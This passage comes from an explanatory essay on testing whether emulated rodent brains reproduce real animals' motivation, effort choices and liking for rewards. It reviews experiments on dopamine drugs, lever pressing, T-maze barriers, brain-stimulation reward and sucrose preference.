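The same experiment tested THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, which increases appetite. A dose of 1 milligram per kilogram raised a from 23 to 31 seconds in rats working for sugar, but didn't reliably change their breakpoint. The drug had no detectable effect on rats working for corn oil, or on rats that had worked for food pellets in an earlier study. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues point out that THC acts on receptors in the taste buds as well as the brain, and that stimulating those in the taste buds makes things taste sweeter. THC may therefore have raised a by making the sugar taste sweeter. An emulated rat with badly modelled taste receptors could likewise have an abnormal value of a, even if its reward circuits were modelled perfectly.

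Two experiments in mice come closest to the slow and unmotivated emulations in the worked example. In *Activation of Ventral Tegmental Area 5-HT2C Receptors Reduces Incentive Motivation*, Valencia-Torres, Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues (2016) gave mice lorcaserin, which activates one type of serotonin receptor and was then an approved obesity drug. The mice worked less for chocolate pellets, as expected of an appetite suppressant. But in the model, the fall came from a rise in δ, with no change in a.

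The team then used a different method to activate the neurons that carry this receptor in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons. They gave those neurons an artificial receptor and switched it on with a drug designed for it. The breakpoint fell again, but this time a dropped and δ did not change. Breakpoints alone would not have shown that the two treatments had different effects.

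| Change | Animals | Breakpoint | a | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access to food | 23 rats | Fell | Fell | No reliable change |
| Corn oil instead of sugar, hungry rats | 23 rats | No reliable change | Higher | No reliable change |
| THC (1 mg/kg), working for sugar | 12 rats | No reliable change | Rose | No reliable change |
| Lorcaserin (10 mg/kg), hungry mice | 9 mice | Fell | No reliable change | Rose |
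| Activating the midbrain neurons, hungry mice | 15 mice, including controls | Fell | Fell | No reliable change |

Earlier work that Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues review fits the same pattern. Larger volumes of sugar solution raise a, and drugs that block dopamine receptors lower it. Some sedating drugs, including the antipsychotic clozapine, lengthen δ.

### Peak rate and decay on a touchscreen

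Hailwood and colleagues used a simpler curve for much the same purpose. Half of their rats had a requirement that rose by four touches each time, and half had the exponential sequence. The team left out the pauses and described how the response rate fell over the session as

rate = peak × e^(−decay × trial number)

The peak served as a measure of the rat's motor output, and the decay as a measure of how well each reward kept the rat responding. In some sessions, the rats could eat ordinary food for an hour beforehand. Their breakpoints fell and the decay became faster, while the peak stayed the same. Up to this point, the method separated motivation from motor output, as a and δ do.

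It was less successful with larger rewards. Giving three pellets instead of one raised the breakpoint but didn't change the curve's peak or decay. If an emulated rat undervalued large rewards, the curve might not show it.

The peak depends on the ratio sequence, so it isn't a pure measure of movement either. Rats on the exponential sequence had a higher peak and a faster decay than the other group, although the two groups had nearly identical breakpoints and were otherwise treated alike. Hailwood and colleagues put this down to the exponential sequence's easy start and rapid rise. The peaks of a rat and its emulation can be compared only if both worked through the same sequence.

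The drug results are harder to interpret. Raclopride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors, lowered the breakpoint at the higher dose without changing the peak. That suggests a loss of motivation, but the team excluded two rats that never touched the screen at that dose, and those rats were the clearest sign that the drug might have impaired movement. Amphetamine raised the breakpoint and slowed the decay, as stronger motivation would. It also made the rats move around more and lowered the peak in the exponential group, so it affected more than one part of the curve.

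### How far to trust the two parameters

In the rats working for sugar or corn oil, the Bradshaw and Killeen model accounted for 98 to 99% of the variation in the group's average response rates, and Valencia-Torres and colleagues obtained similar figures in mice. The model fit individual rats less well, accounting for an average of 94% of the variation for those working for sugar and 88% for those working for corn oil. A test of one emulation against one original would have to use individual curves like these.

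The model has four adjustable parameters and can fit many smooth curves, so a good fit doesn't prove that a and δ correspond to separate processes in the brain. Better evidence comes from changing one thing at a time and checking that only the expected parameter changes, as with hunger and a.

The independence seems to hold better in one direction than the other. Brackney and colleagues alternated six rats between an easy lever close to the floor and a lever near the ceiling that took about fifteen times as much force to press. Rewards became available at unpredictable times, about every two minutes on average, rather than on a progressive ratio. The rats pressed in bursts, and the team estimated the shortest time between presses separately from how often a new burst began.

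A day without food made the rats start bursts of presses more often but did not change the shortest time between presses. The high, stiff lever lengthened that shortest time, as a motor change should, but it also made the rats start fewer bursts, since a reward that takes more effort is less worth pursuing. Weak simulated muscles could therefore make an emulated rat look unmotivated, even though burst frequency is supposed to isolate motivation. If only burst frequency differs from the original animal's, the simulated muscles are probably not the cause. If both measures differ, it makes sense to fix the simulated body first and run the test again.

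Tiredness and fullness also cause problems, because the model treats a and δ as constant through a session. Each pellet motivates a rat less as it fills up, and each press takes longer as it tires. Either change would steepen the curve and bias the fitted parameters.

The exponential sequence reduces this problem. Completing a requirement of 178 takes 891 responses and earns 18 rewards. With steps of four, completing a requirement of 177 takes 4,005 responses and earns 45 rewards. Hailwood and colleagues found almost the same average breakpoint with both sequences, although rats on the linear one did more work per reward, which suggests that exhaustion didn't stop them. They also argue that fullness didn't, because full rats would not have worked harder for three pellets than for one. Hodos and Kalman's results show that these conclusions don't always hold for other rewards and step sizes.

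### What an emulated rat would need

An emulation that has never learned to press a lever has a breakpoint of zero, however motivated it is. The rats in these experiments went through days of training. Before starting the progressive ratio, Hailwood and colleagues required their rats to earn 100 rewards within 45 minutes, first at one touch per reward and then at five. If researchers copied a trained rat, the copy would have to preserve the strengths of the synapses that store the habit. If they trained the emulation afterwards, its synapses would have to change with experience as the rat's do, and a low breakpoint could then result from poor learning rather than low motivation. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the emulation presses readily when a single press earns a reward.

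Eating also has to reduce the emulation's hunger. If the simulated gut sends no signals to the brain, the fortieth pellet is as rewarding as the first. When the work required per pellet rises in small steps, the emulation could reach a higher breakpoint than the original animal for that reason alone. An hour of free food before the session wouldn't lower its breakpoint either, so comparing hungry and fed sessions would quickly reveal the missing signals.

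The hardest part may be giving the emulation a reason to stop pressing. In Killeen's theory, animals slow down because the activity that a reward produces runs out. The brain activity in Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly continued after its input had ended, and a rat model with the same flaw might never slow down. If it pressed four times a second for 45 minutes, it would complete a requirement of more than 1,600 presses on the exponential sequence. That number would depend only on its speed and the length of the session. Programmers could fix this by making the simulated body leave the lever after a certain number of unrewarded presses, but the breakpoint would then measure their rule.

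Simulated muscles don't tire unless someone programs them to, and a simulated rat in an empty chamber has nothing better to do than press the lever. Living rats can groom, explore or rest instead. Researchers can make this competition between activities easier to measure by leaving free but less attractive food on the floor.

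## Choosing between effort and reward

Free food on the floor helps show why a rat has stopped pressing a lever for food. A rat with no appetite should ignore the free food too, while a rat that finds the lever too much trouble should still eat it.

### Pellets for work or chow for nothing

The neuroscientist John Salamone and his colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 1991. Hungry rats could press a lever for high-carbohydrate pellets or eat ordinary laboratory chow without pressing. Rats prefer the pellets, so they pressed for most of their food and ate little chow.

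The team then injected the rats with 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The rats pressed far less and ate significantly more chow, whether a pellet took five presses or one. Injecting haloperidol directly into the nucleus accumbens had the same effect. So did 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys the dopamine fibres there.

Many later experiments used tetrabenazine, which depletes dopamine by stopping neurons from storing it for release. *The Novel Atypical Dopamine Uptake Inhibitor (S)-CE-123 Partially Reverses the Effort-Related Effects* reports that 1 milligram per kilogram reduced lever pressing and increased chow eating in eight rats. A second drug, which slows the removal of released dopamine, partly reversed both changes.

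These rats were still hungry and still preferred pellets. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) reviews the controls. When both foods were freely available, the same low doses changed neither how much the rats ate in total nor which food they preferred. Feeding the rats beforehand reduced both pressing and chow eating. Several kinds of appetite suppressant also reduced pressing, but none increased chow eating. In another version, rats could press seven times for a strong sugar solution or drink a weaker one without pressing. Tetrabenazine shifted them to the weaker solution without changing their preference between the two or their facial reactions to the taste.

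Not every laboratory finds both a fall in lever pressing and a rise in chow eating. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants*, tetrabenazine produced both effects, but haloperidol only reduced pressing. A fall in pressing alone is harder to interpret, because a mild loss of appetite or slowed movement could also cause it.

Combining the free chow with a progressive ratio shows how many presses per pellet a rat will make before it switches to the chow. Rats begin each session at the lever and move to the chow as the requirement rises. If a rat goes two minutes without earning a pellet, the lever stops delivering them. Adding chow to the chamber was enough to make eight rats that had been working on a progressive ratio press much less. Haloperidol and other dopamine blockers lowered the highest ratio the rats reached without reducing how much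 chow they ate. *The VMAT-2 Inhibitor Tetrabenazine Affects Effort-Related Decision Making* (Randall, Lee and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to tetrabenazine, which also reduced pressing.

The free-food control is an easy way to detect several faults in an emulation. If the simulated tongue can't distinguish pellets from chow, the emulation will have no preference when both are free. If its hunger signals are missing, it will eat the wrong amount of both.

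### A barrier in the maze

Salamone's group also built a version in a T-maze, where a corridor leads to two arms, one with four food pellets and one with two. Rats must climb a barrier to reach the four. Untreated rats usually do, but rats with depleted or blocked dopamine more often choose the two pellets.

In control tests without the barrier, treated rats choose the four pellets as usual, so they can still tell the amounts apart and remember which arm holds more. When the arm without a barrier is empty, rats with depleted dopamine climb the barrier and eat, so they are able to climb. In mice, haloperidol did not affect choice when both arms had a barrier.

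A barrier also feels different underfoot, so a rat may avoid it because of its texture rather than the effort. *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* describes a control for this. Because chemotherapy can damage the nerves in the paws, the experimenters put a flat surface with the barrier's texture in the easy arm, so that rats that disliked the texture would meet it in both arms. An emulation with badly calibrated touch sensors would need the same precaution.

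### The usual model and its blind spot

Researchers often describe these choices by subtracting the cost of the work from the value of the reward:

net value = R − k × E

R is the value of the reward, E is the effort needed to get it, and k is the weight the animal gives to effort. Let each pellet be worth 1, and let the weighted effort of the climb, kE, be 1 for a normal rat. Now suppose that something triples kE.

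| Arms of the maze | Normal rat (kE = 1) | Altered rat (kE = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Four pellets behind a barrier, two free | 3 against 2: climbs | 1 against 2: takes the two |
| No barrier | 4 against 2: takes the four | 4 against 2: takes the four |
| Four behind a barrier, other arm empty | 3 against 0: climbs | 1 against 0: climbs |
| A barrier in both arms | 3 against 1: takes the four | 1 against −1: takes the four |

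The altered rat behaves as the dopamine-depleted animals did in every row. But its choices depend only on the product of k, the weight the brain gives to effort, and E, the effort the climb takes. The product is 3 whether the brain gives effort three times its normal weight or weak hind legs make the climb take three times the effort. An emulation with correct reward circuits but weak simulated legs would therefore pass all the controls and still look unmotivated.

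*Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, which simulates the T-maze, takes normal choices without a barrier as evidence that the effect of dopamine loss isn't motor. This conclusion is too strong, because the control excludes only faults that affect running on the flat, and weak hind legs would matter only at the barrier. Testing more barrier heights wouldn't help either. If the effort is some constant c times the barrier's height, choices at ten heights will give a good estimate of k × c but not of k.

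Real animals don't choose the better option every time, so researchers usually fit a probability:

P(hard option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × D))

Here D is the net value of the hard option minus that of the easy one, and β measures how consistently the animal picks the better option. If poor simulated eyesight makes the arms hard to tell apart, β will be low. The emulation will then choose badly even without a barrier, so the fault will at least show up in the controls.

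The subtraction is a hypothesis. *Worth the work?* (Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz, 2023) compared it with formulas in which effort discounts the reward along a curve. When two rhesus monkeys chose between rewards that differed in size and in the effort required, subtraction predicted new choices better. However, how much a given effort reduced a reward's value depended on what the monkey had recently been doing. An emulation tested after an easy session could therefore differ from an original tested after a hard one, even if k was the same in both.

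### Slow animals and the price of time

An emulation that presses a lever slowly can appear to dislike effort even if pressing uses no energy. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 units of reward and takes five presses to earn and 2.5 seconds to fetch and eat. A rat that presses every half-second spends 5 seconds per pellet, so it gains 2 units a second. If chow yields 1 unit a second, the rat should keep pressing. An emulation that takes two seconds per press spends 12.5 seconds per pellet and gains only 0.8 units a second. It does better by eating chow, even though it values both foods as much as the rat does.

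This emulation would also pass the usual controls. It would prefer pellets when neither food required lever pressing, and a meal beforehand would reduce both its lever pressing and its chow eating.

One way to correct for the slow paw is to make both options take equally long. Salamone and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats could press once for two pellets or up to 20 times for four. Flupenthixol, another dopamine blocker, made them choose the four-pellet lever less often, and the extra waiting did not explain the change. An experimenter could time how long an emulation takes to complete the hard option, then delay the easy reward by the same amount.

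Timing each press would also reveal the slow paw, but a slow movement isn't always a motor fault. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a theory by Yael Niv and colleagues in which the background level of dopamine signals the average rate of reward. When rewards are coming quickly, every idle second wastes more, so the animal should hurry. If acting within τ seconds costs C/τ in exertion, and the time costs τ times the average reward rate r, the total is lowest when

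τ = √(C/r)

If a modelling error cut the dopamine signal to a quarter of its proper level, the emulation would act as if r were a quarter as large and take twice as long over each action. A motor fault that quadrupled C would have the same effect. Researchers could tell the two faults apart only by looking inside the emulation or testing the same movement without a reward.

### What dopamine contributes to effort

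Salamone interprets dopamine in the accumbens as helping animals overcome the effort that work requires, which fits the choice experiments well. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) also links striatal dopamine in people to a lower sensitivity to effort. The rival view is that dopamine starts actions and has little to do with weighing the effort they require.

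Almeida-Correa, Wesemann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort, timing and choice*, favour the rival view. They cite recordings in which brief dopamine signals barely reflected upcoming effort, and an experiment in which destroying accumbens dopamine fibres did not bias rats against effort. Results may conflict because they depend on when researchers measure dopamine, which can rise after hard work even if it did not reflect the effort beforehand.

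Their own experiments show how much the design of the task matters. In the standard test, rats can press a lever five times for a pellet or eat free chow. GBR-12909, a drug that raises dopamine by slowing its removal, had no effect on rats in this test. The team then required eight presses per pellet, put 30 seconds between trials and added a light to show when pressing would earn a pellet. With these changes, the drug made the rats press more. Amphetamine reduced pressing in the standard test and increased it in the new one.

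Speed accounted for much of the change. Tetrabenazine made the rats slower to respond, and GBR-12909 made them quicker, partly because they began pressing before the light came on. Responding more quickly gave the rats time to complete more trials in the 30-minute session and earn more pellets. A researcher who counted only pellets would have concluded that GBR-12909 made the rats more willing to work, but the drug had at least partly changed when they worked.

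Unlike rats, the mice were unaffected by even a very high dose of tetrabenazine in the new task, although haloperidol did affect their performance. This is probably because the mice had more dopamine to begin with, about 1.35 times as much in the accumbens, and the drug removed a smaller share of it. An emulated mouse that kept working after a simulated dose of tetrabenazine might therefore be a good copy of a mouse. GBR-12909 improved the mice's performance only when chow was available, so a comparison between an emulation and its original has to include the chow, even if neither eats much of it.

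SFARI's *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* (2026) describes experiments by Gavin Touponse, Neir Eshel and colleagues in which mice had to poke their noses into a port more and more times for the same sugar reward. Fluorescent sensors tracked acetylcholine and dopamine in the accumbens. After hard work, a small class of local neurons released more acetylcholine just before the reward, which made nearby fibres release more dopamine. This increase did not occur with easy rewards. When the team disrupted the acetylcholine signal, the mice gave up sooner as the task became harder but still collected easy rewards normally.

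An emulation could reproduce the firing of every dopamine neuron in the midbrain and still miss this effect, because the boost arises in the accumbens, where acetylcholine acts on the dopamine fibres. Such an emulation would behave normally when sugar took little work to get, but give up too early when it took a lot. The result also complicates the usual formula, because if hard work makes the same drop of sugar more rewarding, then reward (R) depends on effort (E), and the two can't be estimated separately from a few choices.

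A fault in noradrenaline signalling could also affect choices about effort. Borderies, Bornert and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological evidence for the implication of noradrenaline in effort*, gave monkeys clonidine, which lowers noradrenaline. The monkeys squeezed a grip less hard and gave the required force more weight in their choices, but their sensitivity to reward size did not change. In the usual model this looks like a rise in k, so a high k in an emulation wouldn't by itself show that the dopamine system is at fault.

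An animal can choose food normally even when its dopamine is abnormal. *Putting desire on a budget* reports on mice that lived with a progressive-ratio lever and free chow in their home cages. Mice with raised dopamine pressed in longer bouts and reached higher breakpoints, but they started fewer bouts, and the share of the preferred food in their diet stayed the same. A test that compared only what emulated and real mice ate would miss this kind of difference.

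### Rewarding the brain directly

All these tests rely on the emulation's simulated tongue, nose and gut, but brain-stimulation reward bypasses those organs. Experimenters place an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that runs through the hypothalamus, and let the rat press a lever to trigger a short train of electrical pulses. Rats work hard for the pulses and, because the pulses don't fill them up, continue for hundreds of trials. They can also weigh the stimulation against sugar water in the mouth, which suggests that the brain values both on a common scale.

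In the curve-shift method, researchers vary the number of stimulation pulses per second and plot how much the rat works at each setting. If a drug shifts the curve to the left, the rat works as hard for weaker stimulation as it did before for stronger stimulation. Researchers long took such a shift to mean the drug had made the reward system more sensitive.

Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010), in *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act*, showed that this reading is unreliable. They worked with Peter Shizgal, whose laboratory varies both the strength of the stimulation and its "price", the total time for which the rat must hold down the lever. The laboratory measures performance as the share of the available time that the rat spends holding the lever. Plotted against strength and price, this share forms a surface like the corner of a plateau, which the group calls the reward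 mountain. The surface is high where the stimulation is strong and the price is low, and it falls as the pulses weaken or the price rises.

Without the adjustments for the highest and lowest shares of time, the model has two steps:

reward intensity = F^g / (F^g + F_hm^g)

share of time = intensity^a / [intensity^a + (P/P_e)^a]

F is the number of pulses per second, and the reward intensity runs from 0 to 1. F_hm is the value of F that gives half the maximum intensity. P is the work required for each reward, and P_e is the value of P at which the rat spends half its time working for the strongest reward. The exponents g and a determine how steeply the two sides of the mountain fall.

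Suppose F_hm is 50 pulses a second, P_e is 10 seconds and g is 4. When the rat must work 4 seconds for each reward, it gives half its time to stimulation of 45 pulses a second. One drug doubles P_e to 20 seconds. Another lowers F_hm to 39 and leaves P_e unchanged. Under either drug, the rat gives half its time to stimulation of only 35 pulses a second, so the curve-shift method would give the same result for both. Increasing the work required for the strongest stimulation distinguishes the drugs. The rat gives it half its time at 20 seconds of work under the first drug and at 10 seconds under the second, the same as without a drug.

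In seven rats, cocaine acted mainly like the first drug. It raised P_e two- to fourfold, whereas F_hm fell by an average of only about 17%, and in three rats that drop was too small to be reliable. In one rat, raising the work required for each reward from 4 to 10 seconds almost exactly cancelled the shift in the curve. Earlier researchers had misread a greater willingness to work as greater sensitivity. Breakpoints don't distinguish the two either, because an animal may work longer for either reason.

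### What a shift of the mountain can mean

A change in F_hm points to something early in the chain, such as the number of neurons the electrode excites or the effect of each impulse on the cells downstream. A change in P_e has more possible causes:

- The whole range of rewards has become more or less intense.
- Holding the lever feels easier or harder.
- The time spent at the lever seems cheaper or dearer.
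- Grooming, resting and exploring have become less or more attractive.

Hernandez and colleagues think that cocaine most plausibly made the stimulation more rewarding, made the effort or time seem less burdensome, or did both, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these possibilities. Doubling every benefit changes the surface in the same way as halving every burden. The mountain therefore separates sensitivity from willingness to work, but not motivation from the difficulty of the movement.

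The reward-mountain method solves part of the motor problem. It measures price in seconds of holding the lever, so an emulation that presses slowly is at little disadvantage. Weak muscles could still make holding the lever harder and lower P_e. If the simulated paw kept slipping off, the summit of the mountain would also drop, since the emulation couldn't hold the lever down all the time even for the best stimulation at the lowest price.

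The meaning of a shift also depends on which neurons the experimenters stimulate. In *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) used light to stimulate midbrain dopamine neurons directly in seven rats, then gave them GBR-12909. P_e rose in all seven rats, and F_hm fell by 25% to 69% in six. In an earlier experiment with electrical stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, the same drug had shifted P_e but not F_hm.

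The difference makes sense if the drug increases the dopamine that each impulse releases, since fewer impulses are then needed when dopamine neurons are stimulated directly. But the standard account had assumed for decades that the electrode works only by exciting those neurons, which would make the difference hard to explain. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues propose that dopamine neurons and other fibres in the bundle carry reward signals along parallel paths that meet later.

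*Dopamine and Beyond* cites experiments in which large lesions of the accumbens barely reduced the rewarding effect of stimulating the medial forebrain bundle. An emulated rat with a badly modelled accumbens might therefore work normally for electrical stimulation but fail the test with pellets and chow, so a normal reward mountain may not show that all the reward circuits work.

### Stimulating an emulation

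An emulation would be an unusually good subject for these experiments. Experimenters could excite the same neurons on every trial, restore the brain to its earlier state and repeat the trial with a different amount of work required. They could also look for the signal that they can only infer from the mountain. Hernandez and colleagues point out that if someone identified the circuit that computes reward intensity, recording its output would show directly whether a drug had changed the intensity or the cost. That would take difficult surgery in a living rat, whereas every neuron's activity is already available in an emulation. Somebody would still have to work out which neurons matter.

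The electrode in the living rat excites an unknown number of fibres around its tip, so the modellers have to guess how many to stimulate in the emulation. The evidence suggests that the reward depends on the fibres' total firing, which is the number of neurons multiplied by their firing rate. If the electrode excited 200 relevant fibres and the modellers stimulate 100, the emulation will need twice the pulse frequency for the same reward. Its F_hm will then be wrong because of the modellers' guess, even if its brain is a perfect copy.

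The mountain's position along the strength axis is therefore weak evidence, and its movements are better evidence. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013) describes a useful check, which is that changing the duration of each train of pulses should change F_hm but not P_e. Earlier work in rats had supported both predictions. If P_e moved in the emulation, researchers couldn't interpret the mountain's shifts along the price axis in the usual way.

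### Who sets the price of effort?

Stimulation removes the simulated senses from the test but not the simulated body, which has to make the task effortful. A living rat that climbs a barrier uses energy, strains its muscles and gets out of breath. A simulated body does none of this by default, so the only drawback of climbing is the time it takes.

If the simulated body makes climbing effortless, a sound brain emulation could fail the dopamine experiments. In the usual model, k, the weight given to effort, makes no difference when the effort, E, is zero. Even if blocking dopamine tripled k, the emulation would still climb for the four pellets every time. Researchers might conclude that its dopamine system didn't work, when the fault was in the simulated body.

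Adding a fatigue variable creates the opposite problem if the modellers adjust it until the emulation climbs as often as the original rat did. If the brain gave effort twice its proper weight (k), this adjustment would halve the effort of climbing (E), and the emulation's choices would still match the rat's. The match would show only that the product of k and E was right.

As with the rest of the interface, researchers need to set how much effort climbing takes before the test, using other evidence. For example, they could measure how much oxygen living rats use when climbing and how quickly their muscles weaken, then give the simulated body the same properties. The brain also has to sense the effort realistically, through signals from strained muscles, faster breathing and falling energy reserves. If the program instead subtracts a penalty directly from the value of the food, the emulation's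 reluctance to climb comes partly from the programmers' rule.

Even a well-measured effort penalty can't be the same for every climb. *Fatigue modulates dopamine availability and promotes flexible choice reversals during decision making* links fatigue in mice to both dopamine availability and choice in a T-maze, where one arm held 0.1 millilitres of sweetened milk and the other 0.03. A model in which fatigue slowed the legs but didn't affect dopamine would miss part of what fatigue does. Burrell and colleagues also found in monkeys that the penalty for the same effort can grow or shrink depending on recent experience. If the emulated brain doesn't produce that adjustment, the modellers will have to write it as well.

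Movement can itself be rewarding. In *Preference for Exercise vs. More Sedentary Reinforcers*, mice that could run in a wheel, eat sugar pellets or sniff a fruity smell spent much of their time running. Tetrabenazine made them run less and eat more, but did not change the time they spent sniffing. If an emulated mouse never used the wheel, its brain might lack whatever makes running attractive, or its modellers might have made running too effortful. They could check quickly by removing the effort of running from the simulation. If the mouse still ignored the wheel, excessive effort would not be the explanation.

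## Sucrose preference, licking patterns and facial reactions to taste

In the tests described so far, the animal has to press, climb or hold something to get its reward, so its score reflects the effort as well as the reward. Tests of liking remove most of the effort. The crudest compares how much an animal drinks from each of two bottles. Recording each lick gives more information, and the most direct method is to put sugar water in the animal's mouth and film its face.

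### Two bottles

For a sucrose preference test, researchers put a bottle of water and a bottle of weak sugar solution in the cage and measure how much the animal drinks from each:

sucrose preference = sucrose intake / (sucrose intake + water intake)

A score of 50% means the animal drank equally from both bottles. According to *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, Paul Willner and colleagues added the water bottle to an older test that used sugar solution alone. They found that chronic stress lowered rats' preference for sugar and interpreted this as anhedonia, a loss of pleasure. The test is now routine in depression research.

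*Prophylactic Ketamine Treatment Promotes Resilience to Chronic Stress and Accelerates Recovery* describes a typical sucrose preference test. The day before the first test, mice drank sugar solution for two hours to get used to the taste. They then had eight hours with a 1% solution and water in identical bottles, which the experimenters swapped after four hours. No unstressed mouse scored below 65%, so the team classed stressed mice below that score as anhedonic. A fixed cut-off like this is little use for judging an emulation, because an original that scored 95% and an emulation that scored 70% would both pass.

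Several things besides liking affect the score. A rat that drinks only from the left-hand bottle scores 100% or 0%, depending on where the sugar is, unless someone swaps the bottles. A very thirsty animal may drink from whichever bottle it reaches first. Sucrose contains calories, so a hungry animal has a reason besides taste to drink it. An animal that can barely taste sweetness will have little preference, even if its reward circuits work well. *Behavioral and neurophysiological taste responses to sweet and salt are diminished* found that even mild gut inflammation can dull the sense of taste in mice.

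The score also has a ceiling. In *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) gave 25 mice a 12-hour test, and the average preference was 90.5%. The team divided the licks into visits separated by pauses of at least five seconds. If p is the share of visits that go to the sugar bottle, and k is how many times more licks an average sugar visit contains than a water visit, then

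preference = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

A mouse that makes 75% of its visits to the sucrose bottle, and takes three times as many licks per visit there as at the water bottle, has a sucrose preference of 90%. An emulation with the same share of visits but six times as many licks per visit scores 95%, so doubling this ratio raises the score by only five points.

### Learning which bottle is which

The mice in that experiment developed their preference gradually over the 12 hours, because they had to learn where the sugar was. Verharen and colleagues therefore modelled each mouse as a learner that gives each bottle a value. In a simplified version of their model, the value V of a bottle moves after each visit towards the reward r that the mouse found there:

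new V = V + α × (r − V)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for water and ρ for sucrose, so ρ measures how much better the mouse finds the sugar. The probability that its next visit is to the sugar bottle is

P(sucrose) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(sucrose) − V(water)))

Suppose a mouse has a ρ of 3. Once it has learned about both bottles, it values the sugar at 3 and the water at 1, and makes 88% of its visits to the sugar. One emulation of the mouse has the correct ρ but learns so slowly that its values have reached only half those levels, 1.5 and 0.5. A second emulation learns normally but has a ρ of 2, so its values are 2 and 1. The values differ by 1 in both emulations, so both make 73% of their visits to the sugar, even though only the second likes sugar less than the mouse does.

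In simulations based on the real mice, learning explained more of the differences in choice than ρ did until about the 183rd visit. Differences in ρ explained 8.3% of the variation in a two-hour test and 38.7% in a 12-hour one, but many laboratories run the test for only an hour.

Verharen and colleagues also produced a false case of anhedonia by using light to switch off neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of five mice for 20 minutes of a one-hour test. Sucrose preference fell when they did this at the start of the test but not in the middle. A loss of liking should have lowered preference at either time, whereas a learning fault should matter only before the mice have learned which bottle contains sucrose. The results therefore suggest a learning fault, though the group was small.

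In *Towards trans-diagnostic mechanisms in psychiatry*, rats with a faulty dopamine transporter, the protein that clears away released dopamine, had a sucrose preference of only 54%. These rats also failed to learn that a stimulus predicted food, which raises a similar doubt, since they may not have learned where the sugar was. *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons* reports a normal preference in mice whose dopamine neurons lacked this channel, so not every change to dopamine neurons lowers the score.

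Swapping the bottles controls for side bias, but the animals then have to relearn which side has the sugar. A swap disrupted the mice's sugar drinking for up to two hours, so Verharen and colleagues recommend long tests with no swap. With an emulation, researchers could avoid the problem by saving its state before the test and running it twice from there, with the sugar on the left in one run and on the right in the other.

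### How reliable the preference test is

*Reliability of sucrose preference testing* (Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski, 2024) pooled 132 rat studies, most of which compared chronically stressed animals with unstressed ones. It included only studies that withheld food or water for six hours or less. Stressed rats drank an average of 1.44 standard deviations less of the sweet solution, but the results varied widely between experiments.

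If stress reduces liking for sweetness, it should also reduce intake of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. It did, but the effect was less than half as large as with sucrose. Stressed rats are often lighter and small rats drink less, and the effect of stress was also smaller in studies that corrected for body weight. When Berrio and colleagues added studies with longer fasts, each extra hour increased the apparent effect of stress by 0.03 standard deviations, so five extra hours without food or water increased it slightly more than a week of stress did.

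These comparisons are mostly between different laboratories, so other differences between the laboratories could explain the results. The few experiments that reported both preference and weight-corrected intake for the same rats found no difference between the two measures, and rats may be harder to put off the usual saccharin solution. Study quality is a more basic problem. Only 16% of the studies swapped the bottles during the test, and the pattern of results suggested that small studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Berrio and colleagues conclude that the test is an unreliable measure of anhedonia unless researchers control for hunger, thirst and body weight.

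Markov (2022), in *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, adds that some laboratories can't reproduce the fall in preference after stress. *Chronic mild stress paradigm as a rat model of depression* defends the test as a simple measure of sensitivity to pleasure that doesn't depend on learning, but the mouse experiments contradict the claim about learning.

### Counting the licks

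Rats lick five to seven times a second, in bursts separated by pauses. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reviews evidence that the size and number of these bursts have different causes. Burst size, the number of licks in a burst, rises with sugar concentration, so researchers use it as a measure of palatability. Burst number, or how often the animal starts drinking, depends more on motivation and on signals from the gut after swallowing.

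For example, a rat and its emulation might each take 1,200 licks of sugar solution in half an hour, the rat in 20 bursts of 60 licks (about ten seconds per burst) and the emulation in 60 bursts of 20. Weighing the bottles would not reveal this difference. But the emulation's shorter bursts suggest that it likes the sugar less. Its more frequent returns to the bottle suggest that it is more motivated to drink or that its simulated stomach isn't sending fullness signals to the brain.

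Rats show a similar change when researchers make a sweet taste unpleasant by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rats ill. Burst size falls and burst number rises, according to *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*. *A biphasic reduction in a measure of palatability following sucrose consumption* reports that palatability also changes within a meal, dropping quickly as an animal drinks and later recovering. Comparisons of burst size therefore have to use the same part of the meal.

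The definition of a burst can create a false difference. That paper gives half a second as the typical shortest pause between bursts, the gut-inflammation experiment used one second, and Verharen and colleagues used five. With a half-second rule, an emulation whose faulty tongue takes 0.6 seconds per lick would produce only single-lick bursts, so it would appear to dislike sugar. Researchers should first check the interval between licks, using water as well as sugar.

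### Putting the taste in the mouth

Researchers can't count licks if an animal doesn't approach the bottle. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren faced this problem in the 1970s with rats that wouldn't look for food because of brain damage. Grill (2014) recalls in *Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren* that they solved it with the taste reactivity test, delivering the taste into the mouth through a tube and analysing the reaction frame by frame.

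Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, describe a typical procedure. A pump delivers one millilitre of solution over a minute while a camera films the rat's face in a mirror under the transparent floor. Observers score the video in slow motion:

- Positive reactions include rhythmic tongue protrusions, sideways tongue protrusions and licking the paws.
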